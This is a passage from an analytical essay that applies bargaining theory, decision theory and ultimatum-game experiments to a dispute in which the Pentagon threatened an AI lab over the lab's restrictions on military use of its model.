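where r is the government's discount rate and G and L are the shares that the government and the lab demand. The numerator is what delay costs the government, and the denominator is what the government gains if the lab gives in. With the numbers in the example, this is 0.05 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.1 a month. The government's own rate follows in the same way from the lab's discount rate. Each side thus gives in at a pace set by the other's impatience.

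Since only flexible sides give in, each month of holding out makes a side look more stubborn. If each side has a one in ten chance of being stubborn at the start, any flexible side will have given in by the end of 23 months. If both are still holding out then, which happens in one case in a hundred, each can be certain the other is stubborn, and they will never agree.

If delay costs the government 10 percent a month instead of 5, the lab has to give in at a rate of 20 percent a month to keep the government waiting. A lab that holds out then establishes its stubbornness in half the time, about 11.5 months, while the government still needs 23. But both reputations must reach certainty at the same time. If the lab's got there first, a flexible government would give in at that moment, and the lab, anticipating this, would not have conceded shortly before. The government therefore has to give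 in at the very start with a probability of 68 percent. If it doesn't, the lab's estimate of the chance that the government is stubborn rises from 10 to 32 percent, and the two reputations then reach certainty together. So the more impatient side is likely to concede immediately, and if it doesn't, the other side should take it much more seriously.

Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of lecture notes on the model, notes that demanding more also weakens a side. A greedy demand leaves the opponent so little to gain by giving in that it loses almost nothing by waiting. As both sides' chances of being stubborn approach zero, the delay disappears. If there are also many possible kinds of stubbornness, the sides' shares are inversely proportional to their discount rates, as in Rubinstein's model.

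If the Pentagon was fighting this kind of war of nerves, the standoff would probably have been long and ended with one side suddenly giving in completely. A deadline a few days away doesn't fit that pattern well. The Pentagon also kept using Claude during the talks, so it could have waited for months.

### Costly disputes without secrets

In both theories, one side harms itself because the other is unsure what kind of opponent it faces. Strikes raised the question of whether such self-harm requires this uncertainty. A union and a firm that have bargained for decades know a good deal about each other, yet they sometimes lose weeks of wages and production before signing a contract they could have signed at the start.

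Haller and Holden (1990), in *A letter to the editor on wage bargaining*, and Fernandez and Glazer (1991), in *Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents*, modified Rubinstein's model to separate rejecting an offer from striking. A union that rejects an offer can strike or keep working at the old wage while it bargains. Striking hurts the union immediately, yet in some equilibria it strikes for several periods before the two sides agree, even though both are rational and know everything about each other.

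This is possible because each side's behavior depends on what has already happened. Suppose the government can suspend its use of the lab's model at a cost to itself of 5 a month. Both sides expect the lab to make a concession worth 20 after two months of suspension, but to concede nothing if the government resumes its purchases early. Suspending is then in the government's interest, since it loses 10 and gains 20. The lab would prefer to concede at once and avoid the suspension. But if it expects the government to treat an early offer as weakness and push for far more, it will wait out the two months. Given these expectations, neither side gains by acting differently on its own.

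Busch and Wen generalized the strike models and found when costly delay can occur. It can occur only if the later agreement can repay a side for hurting itself during the dispute. In one of their examples, any sacrifice hurts the player who makes it more than it helps the other, so no offer can compensate for it and the two sides agree immediately. When delay is possible, its maximum length depends on what the parties receive during the dispute, not on their patience.

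This explanation is limited because the same model also has equilibria in which the two sides settle at once, and it gives no reason to expect one equilibrium rather than another. Still, it shows that a fully informed and rational government could carry out a self-harming threat. The model applies best to harm that the government can stop when the lab concedes, such as suspending a contract for a month, which resembles a strike. It applies less well to harm that is hard to reverse, such as moving all classified work to another supplier.

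According to Chun and colleagues, parties with full information may also fight because fighting can change who holds power later. In their model, a union that loses a strike may dissolve, so the firm may prefer a strike to any settlement that leaves the union intact. Caring more about the future makes a strike more likely. Similarly, a government that drops its only supplier has to bring rivals into its classified systems, which gives it several suppliers to choose from in every later negotiation. If that is worth more than 40 to the government, it gains by dropping the lab even if no other lab learns anything from the episode.

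### Making it costly to back down

A threatener can also try to remove its own temptation to relent. Schelling held that being unable to retreat is often a strength in bargaining, because it leaves the next move to the opponent. In an example from Slantchev's lecture notes, two states in a crisis each choose whether to escalate. If only one escalates, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both escalate, each loses 5. When neither can commit itself, each escalates with a probability of 20 percent and expects to lose 0.2. If one state first makes itself unable to hold back, the other gives way because it would rather lose 1 than 5.

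The opponent has to see the commitment in time, and the commitment has to be irreversible. Governments struggle to meet the second condition because they can usually repeal their own orders. Their threats are more credible when carrying them out requires no further decision. A contract that lapses on Friday unless someone renews it is a more believable threat than one that the defense secretary would have to cancel on Friday. A government can also delegate the decision. In Slantchev's example, a president tells a foreign rival that he would gladly sign a generous agreement but that Congress would never ratify it.

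The political scientist James Fearon proposed a less mechanical form of commitment in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). A leader who makes a threat in public and then backs down may lose the respect of voters, allies or his own party. Fearon called these losses audience costs, and argued that they grow as a crisis goes on. In the supplier game, suppose a public ultimatum lowers the government's payoff from backing down by 45. Once the lab has refused, the threat is credible because renewing the contract is worth only 35 to the government, while dropping the lab is worth 40.

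Audience costs arise only if someone notices that the official backed down, holds it against him, and cares about this more than about the damage from going ahead. A newspaper reader might mind a broken ultimatum, while a commander who uses Claude every day would probably be relieved. The threat is also weaker if the official can describe a retreat as a success. A lab should therefore look at how specific the public demand is and how hard it would be for the official to claim success if the lab doesn't meet it.

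In a later paper, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon contrasted tying one's hands in this way with sinking costs, which means spending money that one can't get back. Sunk costs don't change the government's later choice, but they can still reveal what kind of government it is. An official who values a restricted model at 30 would rather drop the lab, an outcome he values at 40. If he can't convince the lab of this, he ends up with 40, so he would spend up to 60 to get the unrestricted model, worth 100. A bluffer who values the restricted model at 80 would spend no more than 20. If the lab sees the government spend 25 on the dispute, it can conclude that the government is not bluffing.

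Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. The supplier game shows why. If the lab gives in, an official who spent 25 has still lost it, while one who created audience costs of 45 loses nothing. But if the lab refuses, the government that tied its hands drops the lab and gets 40 instead of the 80 it could otherwise have kept. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, but this depends on their being able to choose how large a cost to create. An official who makes an offhand threat on television may not have considered the size of the cost.

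If even these measures cannot make a threat credible, Schelling suggested threatening only a chance of the harm. Slantchev illustrates this with a modified game of chess, in which both players pay a heavy fine if one player's queen and the other's knight have both crossed the middle of the board. Neither player would make the move that completed this position. But if they pay only when a die comes up six, one of them may well make the move and wait for the other to retreat.

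A government can run the same kind of risk with a supplier. Suppose the lab would lose 50 if the contract ended and 20 if it gave up its restrictions. A flexible lab will give way if it thinks refusing carries more than a 40 percent chance of a breakdown. The government thinks the lab is equally likely to be flexible or to never yield. It would gain 20 from a flexible lab and lose 40 if the contract broke down with a stubborn one, so it will accept a risk of breakdown of up to 50 percent. It can therefore threaten a 45 percent risk, which is enough to make a flexible lab give way, but it would not accept a certain breakdown.

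The range of useful risks may be narrow. In Slantchev's example, a defender that threatens certain harm resists a challenge only if it thinks the probability that the challenger is tough is below 80 percent. Being able to threaten only a risk of harm raises that cutoff to 83 percent. The risk must also be beyond the threatener's control. In Washington, it could come from other agencies that start to remove the model on their own initiative, contractors that drop the lab as a precaution, or a president who takes up the quarrel. A lab should therefore worry more when officials start processes they can't easily stop than when they promise disaster.

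When both sides commit themselves at once, they can end up carrying out threats that neither wanted to carry out. Slantchev describes the mobilizations of 1914 this way. In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model of bargaining, two parties announce demands, and each then learns how much it would lose by backing down. If the demands are incompatible and neither backs down, they get nothing. According to the economist Dutta, Crawford found that the parties can typically avoid this outcome if large losses from backing down are likely, but that some risk of disagreement is unavoidable if such losses are sufficiently unlikely. A party that expects its opponent to hold firm will avoid making an incompatible demand, but one that expects its opponent to back down is tempted to demand too much, and occasionally neither can back down. A lab that refuses in public, as Anthropic did, also increases what it would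 lose by backing down.

### Officials who do not bear the loss

The supplier game treats the government as a single person who feels the whole loss of 40. In practice, analysts and commanders lose the model, the budget pays for the replacement, and a political appointee decides. He may also enjoy the punishment or get political credit for it. Let s be the share of the government's loss that this official feels, v the value he places on punishing the lab, and k what backing down would cost him personally. He will carry out the threat if

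v + k > 40s.

v + k must exceed 40 if the official feels all of the loss, but only 4 if he feels a tenth of it. In the second case the threat is still self-harming for the government, but it doesn't harm the official.

The best-developed models of this problem again concern unions. Chun and colleagues summarize a theory by Orley Ashenfelter and George Johnson in which union members sometimes expect a larger raise than the firm will pay. A leader who signs for less may lose his position, so he prefers to let them strike until lost wages have lowered their expectations, even though the strike is against their interest. Chun and colleagues add that leaders may have political aims that the members don't share. A defense secretary is in a somewhat similar position, except that the people his decision hurts cannot vote him out.

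This changes how a lab should read statements of need. The defense official who stressed how urgently the Pentagon needed Claude was describing what the Pentagon would lose. Hegseth, who objected to a company dictating terms, was the one with the power to carry out the threat. His objection is evidence about v and k, while the official's remark is almost no evidence about s. Anthropic could have been entirely right about how much the military needed Claude and still have underestimated the threat.

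An official who values punishment for itself should also behave differently from one who is building a reputation. The official building a reputation needs other suppliers to be watching and has no reason to harm the government more than the lesson requires. An official who values punishment for itself will want to punish even in private, and may choose a measure that hurts the lab far more than losing the government's business would.

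Some officials carry out a threat because they underestimate the harm. Chun and colleagues count optimism among the causes of strikes, and John Hicks, who wrote about strikes decades before the formal models, thought most were "the result of faulty negotiation". An official whose advisers tell him a rival model will be ready in a month may think dropping the lab is worth 85. He would carry out the threat in good faith and discover the other 45 in losses later.

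### What a lab can learn from a threat

A lab rarely knows which of these mechanisms it faces, but it can update its estimate by considering how much more likely a resolved government is than a bluffing one to do what the lab has just seen. A resolved government is one that would have dropped the lab after a refusal even without a public commitment. Suppose the lab starts with a 20 percent chance that the government is resolved, then sees four things happen in turn. The probabilities are invented, and each takes the earlier steps as given.

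| What the lab sees | Chance if resolved | Chance if bluffing | Lab's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials say privately that they will leave | 95% | 90% | 21% |
| They set a deadline | 80% | 60% | 26% |
| They repeat the ultimatum in public | 60% | 20% | 51% |
| They sign a contract for a replacement | 50% | 10% | 84% |

The calculation is easiest in odds, where a 20 percent chance is 1 to 4, or 0.25. Each observation multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities in its row, so the private warning multiplies them by 95/90 and the replacement contract by 5.

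The private warning is cheap talk, meaning that the sender loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. A bluffing government has almost as much reason to send it as a resolved one, so the lab learns very little from it, however angry the official sounds. Cheap talk can be informative when the two sides want the same thing, for instance when the government warns that a new law will soon forbid the contract. Here a bluffing government wants the lab to believe its threat, so the lab can't distinguish it from a resolved one by words alone.

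A private deadline adds only a little credibility, since an official can quietly extend it. A public ultimatum exposes him to audience costs, so fewer bluffers would risk one. It can also lead a bluffer to carry out the threat. The lab puts the chance that the government was resolved from the beginning at only 51 percent, but if half of the bluffers who issue an ultimatum would later find retreat too embarrassing, it should put the chance of being dropped at about 76 percent.

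A signed replacement contract is a signal because it costs money, and it also makes leaving easier for the government. Firms take similar steps before a strike. *Wage Bargaining with Time Varying Threats*, by Peter Cramton and Joseph Tracy (1994), mentions stockpiling 30 days of inventory before the deadline and planning to hire replacement workers. If the deadline is close and the government has signed nothing, the lab should lower its estimate from 51 to 37 percent.

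These ratios depend heavily on what else could explain each step. The Pentagon had just signed xAI's contract for classified work when Hegseth met Amodei, but a department that simply wanted a second supplier might have done the same. If bluffing governments would sign such a contract 30 percent of the time rather than 10, the signing would raise the lab's estimate from 51 percent to only 64 percent. The lab should also avoid counting one event twice. If a deadline becomes known only through the public ultimatum, multiplying the odds once for the deadline and again for the ultimatum would exaggerate the danger.

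## How a lab should respond to a costly threat

The lab's response should depend on how much the punishment would hurt it, as well as on how likely the government is to carry out the threat. If the punishment would ruin the lab, giving in might be sensible even when the threat is probably a bluff.

### Weighing a single threat

Let p be the chance that the government will punish the lab for refusing, L what the lab would lose if punished, and K what it would lose by conceding. A lab that considers each threat on its own should concede if pL is greater than K. With L = 100 and K = 30, it should concede if p is above 0.3. If conceding would also lead to later demands that would lose it another 40, K rises to 70 and the threshold to 0.7.

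In the earlier example, a public ultimatum raised the lab's estimate that the government was resolved from 26 to 51 percent. If only resolved governments carry out their threats, a lab with a threshold of 0.3 should then concede. A lab with a threshold of 0.7 should hold out unless the government signs a replacement contract, which raises the estimate to 84 percent. A lab can also raise its threshold by reducing its loss, L. Finding enough other customers to halve L would raise a threshold of 0.3 to 0.6.

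*Anthropic and the Department of War*, by the AI blogger Zvi (2026), reported prediction market odds from shortly before the Pentagon's deadline. The markets gave a 14 percent chance that Anthropic would comply, a 16 percent chance of a supply chain risk designation, and a 23 percent chance that the government would use the Defense Production Act. Assuming that neither measure would have followed compliance, the chances after a refusal were about 19 percent for the designation and 27 percent for use of the Act. On those odds, the risk of designation alone justified conceding only if designation would harm Anthropic more than five times as much as conceding would.

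These quantities are partly guesses, and the threatener can influence them. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a lecture given in 1959, lists four ways to make a costly threat plausible, from binding oneself irrevocably to appearing irrational. All four raise the victim's estimate of p. A government that knows a lab follows the case-by-case rule only needs to raise that estimate above 0.3.

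### Refusing as a policy

Suppose instead that the lab refuses every such threat, and the government knows it. In the supplier game, the government then can't gain the 20 it wants by making a threat, and it would lose 40 by carrying one out, so it has no reason to threaten the lab.

Refusing hurts the lab only if the government threatens and punishes it anyway. If the chance of that is q, a lab that always refuses loses 100q on average. A lab that always concedes loses 30 whenever the government makes a demand, and the government has every reason to make one. Refusing is therefore the better policy if q is below 0.3.

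This is the same threshold as before, applied to a different probability. The case-by-case rule uses the chance of punishment once a threat has arrived. The policy calculation uses the chance, before any threat, that a government will punish a lab even though it is known for refusing. The first might be 90 percent when the second is 5 percent.

A lab with a good policy can therefore face a threat that is almost certainly real. The lab then loses 90 on average if it refuses and 30 if it concedes. Whether it should still refuse depends on whether a good reason to adopt a policy is also a good reason to follow it when breaking it would lose less.

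### Intending what one would regret doing

Philosophers worked on this problem during the Cold War, mostly from the threatener's side. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because a bluff would probably leak. Retaliating would be wrong because it would kill millions of innocent people. Yet forming the intention seems right, because it will very likely prevent the attack, leaving nothing to retaliate against. Kavka concluded that it can be right to intend an act that would be wrong to carry out.

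Kavka also argued that a rational and moral person could not form the intention to retaliate. He called such a person "a captive in the prison of his own virtue", who would know that there would be conclusive reasons against retaliating when the time came and that determination would not remove them.

In *Devils Bargains* (1984), David Lewis described two ways out of the first paradox. One, Anthony Kenny's, is that forming the intention was wrong. The other, David Gauthier's, is that carrying it out is right. According to Dworkin's *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), Kavka and Lewis treated the justification of a threat and the justification of carrying it out as logically independent. Dworkin agreed with Gauthier that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

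In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier withdrew his earlier defense of carrying out failed threats. His new example resembles the supplier game. Two farmers share a lane to the public road, and the one who lives further along it stops helping with repairs. The nearer farmer threatens to let the lane decay, although she would rather repair it alone than lose it. If the threat fails and she carries it out, she ends up worse off than if she had never made it. By contrast, suppose a farmer promises to help with a neighbor's harvest in return for help with her own. Keeping the promise takes work, but she still ends up better off than if she had never made it.

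Gauthier's test is whether carrying out a commitment leaves a person better off than never having made it. A single costly threat normally fails this test, but a policy of making threats can pass. Suppose a government has won concessions worth 20 from each of three labs by threatening to drop them. If it then carries out the threat against a fourth lab, it loses 40 but is still 20 ahead. The policy cannot include what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would wipe out all the policy's gains if carried out.

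He adds that a policy of resisting threats may be rational, and a lab can apply his test to that policy too. If refusing has spared it four demands that would have cost 30 each, it can lose 100 by refusing a fifth and still be 20 ahead. But if the punishment would destroy the company, the earlier savings would not make up for it, and the lab should give in unless conceding would be equally ruinous. Since the lab can foresee this, it cannot sincerely adopt a policy of refusing regardless of the punishment.

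### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a less forgiving policy in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). In causal decision theory, a standard account, an agent compares the effects of her possible acts and takes the past as fixed. A functional decision theorist treats her choice as the output of a procedure, which anyone who predicted her accurately had, in effect, already worked out. Levinstein and Soares describe her in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) as asking which output of her decision function would lead to the best outcome. When she imagines choosing differently, she also imagines that the predictor predicted differently.

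Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of a self-harming threat. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim pays her $1,000 within a day, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. A victim who follows causal decision theory pays, because $1,000 is less than $1,000,000, and is therefore safe to threaten. A victim who follows functional decision theory would refuse, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly would not start the program.

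Yudkowsky and Soares then consider a blackmailer who wrongly expects payment 0.09 percent of the time. A victim who always refuses loses $900 on average, while one who always pays loses $1,000. A functional decision theorist therefore refuses even after receiving the letter, when she knows that the prediction was wrong and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000. She would pay if the error rate were above 0.1 percent, which is the ratio of the $1,000 payment to the $1,000,000 loss (K/L).

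Many people find this hard to accept. Schwarz, a philosopher who has criticized the theory, traces the theory to the intuition that a pattern of behavior is rational if it is good for the agent. Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, defends the theory against a critic who imagines a blackmailer with only one chance in a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) of picking a victim who won't pay. That victim suffers by keeping to a policy that has already failed her. Heighn's defense is that such victims are extremely rare, which is true but doesn't make the outcome any better for a victim who does exist.

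A lab can avoid much of this dispute by acting early, because under both theories it should make a binding commitment to refuse if it can do so before the threat arrives and the threatener will see it. A company can approximate such a commitment by publishing its restrictions, writing them into contracts and hiring people who would leave if it dropped them. These steps raise K, so that refusing remains the better choice even when a threat is real. Zvi thought Anthropic had done this, perhaps without meaning to. It had recruited staff and won business customers as a responsible company, and might have lost a large fraction of its employees by giving in.

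### When refusing does not deter

Refusing works best as a policy when punishing the lab would be a pure loss to the government and the government can predict the lab's answer. A government that values making an example of the lab at more than 40 will punish it even though it foresees the refusal. The lab then cannot deter the punishment, so its choice depends only on whether L is larger than K.

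The Pentagon showed signs of such motives. Zvi cites reports that it hoped the negotiations would also force OpenAI, Google and xAI to accept all lawful uses. He also quotes a senior official's promise to "make sure they pay a price for forcing our hand like this", which sounds more like a wish to punish. Either motive makes a reputation for refusing less useful to a lab.

The government may also misjudge whether the lab will give in. The blog post *Iran and FDT* (2026) calls Iran the nearest real example of a state that never gives in, and argues that the policy has served it badly. Each new American administration can persuade itself that Iran will fold, so Iran's past refusals lose some of their deterrent value every four to eight years, and Iran has endured decades of sanctions and bombing. Iran is an imperfect test because, as the post acknowledges, its leaders did not choose this stance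 as a bargaining policy; domestic politics makes it hard for them to concede. A reader replied that functional decision theory advises refusal only against threateners who can predict the target well, and that threateners almost never can.

A lab faces the same turnover among officials, so refusing one defense secretary may not convince the next that it will refuse again. Suppose that in 60 percent of cases the government wrongly expects the lab to concede, and that it carries out its threat in half of those cases. Then q is 0.3, and refusing no longer has an advantage.

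### Commitment races

A known policy of refusal also does little good if the government has already made backing down too damaging to itself. Each side therefore has a reason to commit before the other. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), a post mainly about advanced AI systems, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that agents who care only about consequences will yield to any commitment they learn about, so each wants to commit as soon as possible, even before it has thought the decision through. If both commit at the same time, they can lock themselves into a disaster.

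Kokotajlo notes that a commitment can influence only someone who has learned of it, so "first" here does not refer to clock time. *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that the original contract bound the Pentagon to Anthropic's usage policy. So Anthropic had committed itself well before Hegseth set a deadline. But that commitment did nothing to restrain him if he had not noticed it or had taken the restrictions for an opening position.

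The two sides can also come into conflict when each believes it is defending itself. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies but use different formulas for a fair bargain, so each sees the other's reasonable request as bullying. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official quoted by Zvi, saw a similar clash of principles between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

Conditional commitments may not prevent conflict. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), accepts that agents can avoid some obvious mistakes by making their commitments conditional, but argues that they still have an incentive to limit how far their choices depend on each other's and can end up with incompatible demands. Each side may decide beforehand that the risk of conflict is worth taking, even if both would regret the conflict itself. Some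 researchers hope to make such conflicts less harmful, for instance with surrogate goals, which redirect threats toward something that matters less. Meanwhile, a lab can at least make very few commitments and ensure that the officials who might threaten it know what they are.

### Reasons to give way

A lab may owe an elected government some deference. Ball opposed the Pentagon's harsher threats, but he thought that the principle behind its demand made sense and that a private company regulating the military's use of AI "doesn't sound quite right". He also found that researchers at other frontier labs held views similar to Anthropic's or stricter. If all the labs wrote these views into their contracts, a government with the voters' support might be unable to buy an unrestricted model at any price, and voters could not remove the executives responsible.

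*The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* argues that a company must obey the law, which includes freedom of contract, but has no further duty to act against its conscience because an official demands it. It adds that a lab actually compelled by a statute should obey or accept the penalty for civil disobedience. This seems right about threats to punish a lab outside the normal legal process. It is less convincing about a valid order under the Defense Production Act, which a lab with a policy of refusing threats should probably treat as law and challenge in court. The post also warns that secrecy may prevent a lab from challenging an unlawful use of its model, which is a reason to settle the terms beforehand.

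A lab may also mistake ordinary bargaining for extortion. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tries to distinguish them by comparing outcomes with what would have happened by default. In extortion, giving in leaves the victim worse off than the default, and carrying out the threat leaves the extorter worse off too. But people disagree about the default. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* observes that without an agreed default, one could describe not blowing up someone's car as a charitable gift. A lab that follows the advice never to respond to blackmail must therefore still decide what counts as blackmail, which is most of the difficulty.

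A lab can use, as a workable default, the position it would be in if it had never dealt with the government. Ending a contract with proper notice returns the lab roughly to that position, so it should treat a demand backed only by the threat of termination as a negotiation and can change its terms if the business is worth it. A designation that drives away unrelated customers leaves the lab worse off than if it had never sold to the military, so a policy of refusing demands backed by that threat has a purpose. The Pentagon made both threats at once, so Anthropic could reasonably have bargained over the contract while refusing to concede anything to avoid the designation.

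A lab might also do more good by staying. If it leaves and a rival supplies an unrestricted model, the government can continue the surveillance the lab objected to, and the lab can no longer advise on when the models are unreliable. This argument is strongest when a good substitute is ready. If the substitute is poor, as Grok seemed to be in February, refusing may at least delay the surveillance. But a lab that stays by giving up its restrictions keeps only informal influence, and the same argument can be made for the next concession. A lab that stays for this reason should decide in advance what would make it leave.

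### Between conceding and refusing

An orderly handover lets a lab refuse a demand without leaving the military without a supplier. Zvi proposed that the Pentagon arrange a smooth move to a competitor and then end its contract with Anthropic. The contract was worth $200 million, less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, so the company could easily afford to lose it.

Suppose a plain refusal carries a 40 percent chance of a punishment that costs the lab 100. The expected loss is 40, so the lab would do better to concede at a cost of 30. If the lab offers a handover when it refuses, the government may become more likely to leave but less likely to punish. Suppose there is now a 70 percent chance that the government simply ends the contract, which costs the lab 10, and a 15 percent chance of the full punishment. The expected loss falls to 22, which makes refusing better than conceding. A handover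 will not satisfy an official who mainly wants to punish, however, so in that case the numbers would hardly change.

The two sides can also narrow the disputed term. According to Zvi, the Pentagon said it had no intention of crossing either red line, and one of its own directives already restricted autonomous weapons, though it could reverse that directive at any time. A contract could have repeated the relevant laws and the directive as they stood at signing. Anthropic would have kept its protection if the directive later changed, and the Pentagon could have said it had accepted only the government's own limits. According to Ball, Amodei's position is that autonomous weapons will become essential but today's models are not ready, so the parties could also have replaced the weapons ban with a reliability test. Such a test would not resolve an objection to mass surveillance, which might be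 worse if it worked well.

Any concession made under threat may encourage further threats. A lab can limit this risk by offering only what it would have offered to a government that simply asked. It can also demand something in return, such as a written assurance that there will be no designation.

In theory, a lab can discourage threats even if it sometimes gives in. Suppose the government has bound itself to punish any refusal, and the lab concedes with probability x. By threatening, the government then expects

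100x + 40(1 − x),

which is less than the 80 it already has if x is below two thirds. A lab that conceded 65 percent of the time would thus leave the government nothing to gain. It would also face punishment in only 35 percent of the cases in which a threat came anyway. But the government would have to believe that the lab was really leaving the decision to chance, and employees who care about a red line are unlikely to accept one that holds a third of the time.

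Making the refusal easier for officials to accept is more practical. In the earlier example, a public ultimatum reduced the value of backing down and renewing the contract from 80 to 35, so the government preferred to drop the lab. If new wording lets the defense secretary claim success, his embarrassment falls from 45 to 15, renewing is worth 65, and he has reason to keep the contract. Zvi thought even an order under the Defense Production Act might let both sides save face, if it changed the terms on paper without Anthropic's consent and the Pentagon never used it to cross the red lines or to demand a model without safeguards.

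Publicity makes such settlements harder. Zvi hesitated to write about the dispute because he feared that doing so would harden positions and turn a negotiating tactic into a real event. But a policy of refusal deters only governments that know about it. A lab should therefore publish its few fixed limits before any dispute begins, and refuse particular demands as quietly as the other side allows.

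## Experiments on carrying out costly threats

A lab that refuses a government's demand has to predict whether the government will punish it even if doing so would also hurt the government. Economists have studied this kind of choice for more than forty years, mostly with the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. The players are anonymous and play each opponent only once, so a responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer.

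The responder's threat to reject an offer is self-harming. The government is in a similar position if it must either accept a restricted model or go without it.

### Rejecting unfair offers

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first ultimatum experiment in 1982. The figures here come from Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*. Twenty-one proposers each had 4 or 10 German marks to divide. They offered 37 percent on average, and seven offered half. When the players returned a week later, the average offer fell to 32 percent, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

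Later experiments confirmed the pattern. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that proposers usually offer 40 to 50 percent of the money and that responders almost always accept such offers. Acceptance rates fall quickly towards zero for offers below 20 percent. Confusion is a poor explanation for these rejections, since responders become less willing to accept low offers as they play more rounds against strangers.

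Players also seem to do little backward induction. Experimenters tracked what players looked up on the screen in games with several rounds of offers and a shrinking sum of money. Players made their early offers before checking how much money would be left in later rounds, and they rejected unfair first offers when no later round could give them as much. A lab that works out the government's best last move, as in the supplier game, may be wrong to assume that officials make the same calculation.

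Responders may care how much damage they do for each unit they give up. Someone who rejects an offer of 20 out of 100 gives up 20 to make the proposer lose 80, so each unit of self-harm does four units of damage. If the offer is 40, each unit does only 1.5. Güth and Kocher cite experiments that varied this ratio and conclude that it can be crucial. In the earlier example, ending the contract cost each side 40, and a supply chain risk designation raised the losses to 50 for the government and 100 for the lab. The designation doubles the damage per unit of self-harm, so an official who thinks like a responder might find it easier to carry out than a simple termination.

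Anger also contributes to rejections. Responders rejected fewer unfair offers when experimenters made them wait before answering. They rejected more under time pressure, although this effect disappeared with repetition. A tight deadline may make the target of a threat more likely to refuse out of anger, but this probably matters less for a company with several days to decide and lawyers to consult.

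### Raising the price of punishment

The German players were giving up pocket money. To test larger sums on a research budget, economists went to countries with lower wages.

Slonim and Roth (1998), in *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, had 82 responders in Slovakia play ten rounds each, with a new opponent every time. The sum to divide was 60, 300 or 1,500 crowns, depending on the session. Cameron (1999), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, had students at an Indonesian university play once for 5,000 rupiah and then again for 5,000, 40,000 or 200,000, with about 30 to 40 pairs at each level. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, varied the stakes by a factor of 1,000 in Indian villages, the widest range of the three. A blog summary of their study, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), gives the rejection rates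 for the two largest sums.

| Country | Sum to divide | Offers counted | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 2.5 hours' wages | Below half | 26% |
| Slovakia | 12.5 hours' wages | Below half | 16% |
| Slovakia | 62.5 hours' wages | Below half | 14% |
| Indonesia | About 2 days' spending | All | 31% |
| Indonesia | About 18 days' spending | All | 9% |
| Indonesia | About 3 months' spending | All | 10% |
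| India | About a month's income | All | Over 25% |
| India | About a year's income | All | 4% |

The rejection rates are not comparable between countries, partly because the Indian experiment encouraged proposers to make low offers. Within each country, responders rejected offers less often when rejection cost them more. The Slovak data are the clearest evidence of this because they include similar offers at different stakes. When proposers offered between 35 and 40 percent, responders rejected 11 of 27 offers at the lowest stakes, 3 of 31 at the middle stakes and none of 13 at the highest.

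Raising the stakes had much less effect on how often responders rejected very low offers. Slonim and Roth's statistical model predicts that going from the lowest to the highest stakes cuts the rejection rate for an offer of 25 percent from 78 to 33 percent. For an offer of 5 percent, the rate falls only from 99 to 94 percent. At the highest stakes, responders rejected nine of 16 offers between 20 and 25 percent, giving up more than 12 hours' wages each time. One student in Cameron's experiment turned down 41,000 rupiah, roughly a month's spending.

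Several other studies found no effect of stakes. Carpenter, Verhoogen and Burks (2005) raised the sum from $10 to $100 and saw no significant change. *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games* (Karagözoğlu and Urhan, 2016) surveys this literature and reports mixed results. Small samples are probably one reason some studies found no effect. Slonim and Roth also detected no effect in their first round, and they calculated that an experiment of that size would detect the difference they later measured less than one time in twenty.

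So responders do reject offers less often as rejection costs them more, but the rate falls slowly. The claim that rejection nearly vanishes depends heavily on the games in India with a year's income at stake, in which responders rejected one of 24 offers. With so few games, the true rate could be as high as 21 percent.

A government's place on this scale is unclear. Anthropic's contract was a tiny part of the Pentagon's budget, so in money terms the Pentagon resembled a responder playing for a trivial sum. Losing the only model in its classified systems was a much larger stake, but an official does not feel that loss the way a villager feels the loss of a year's income.

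### Deciders who do not pay

Cameron also had 40 pairs play for imaginary money. Proposers made offers about as generous as those in the real game, but responders rejected 45 percent of them when the imaginary sum was 200,000 rupiah, compared with 10 percent when that sum was real. Raising the imaginary sum from 5,000 to 200,000 rupiah had no significant effect on rejections. People seem to punish more when it costs them no real money, and to take little notice of the imaginary cost.

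This is the closest these experiments come to an official who feels none of the government's loss. The comparison is imperfect because an imaginary rejection doesn't hurt the proposer either, whereas an official's decision harms real people. The size of the imaginary stakes can also affect what people accept. Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe a study in which professional lawyers stated the smallest offer they would accept in a hypothetical game. On average, they wanted 36% of $10 but only about 26% of $10,000.

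In a three-player version of the game, the proposer divides the money among all three players, the responder accepts or rejects the division for everyone, and the third player has no say. According to Güth and Kocher, neither the proposer nor the responder seemed to care much about the third player, although a later experiment run through a newspaper found some concern. Commanders who rely on Claude, and contractors who would have to remove it, are in roughly the third player's position. If a defense secretary is like most responders, he will give their losses little weight unless they can make trouble for him.

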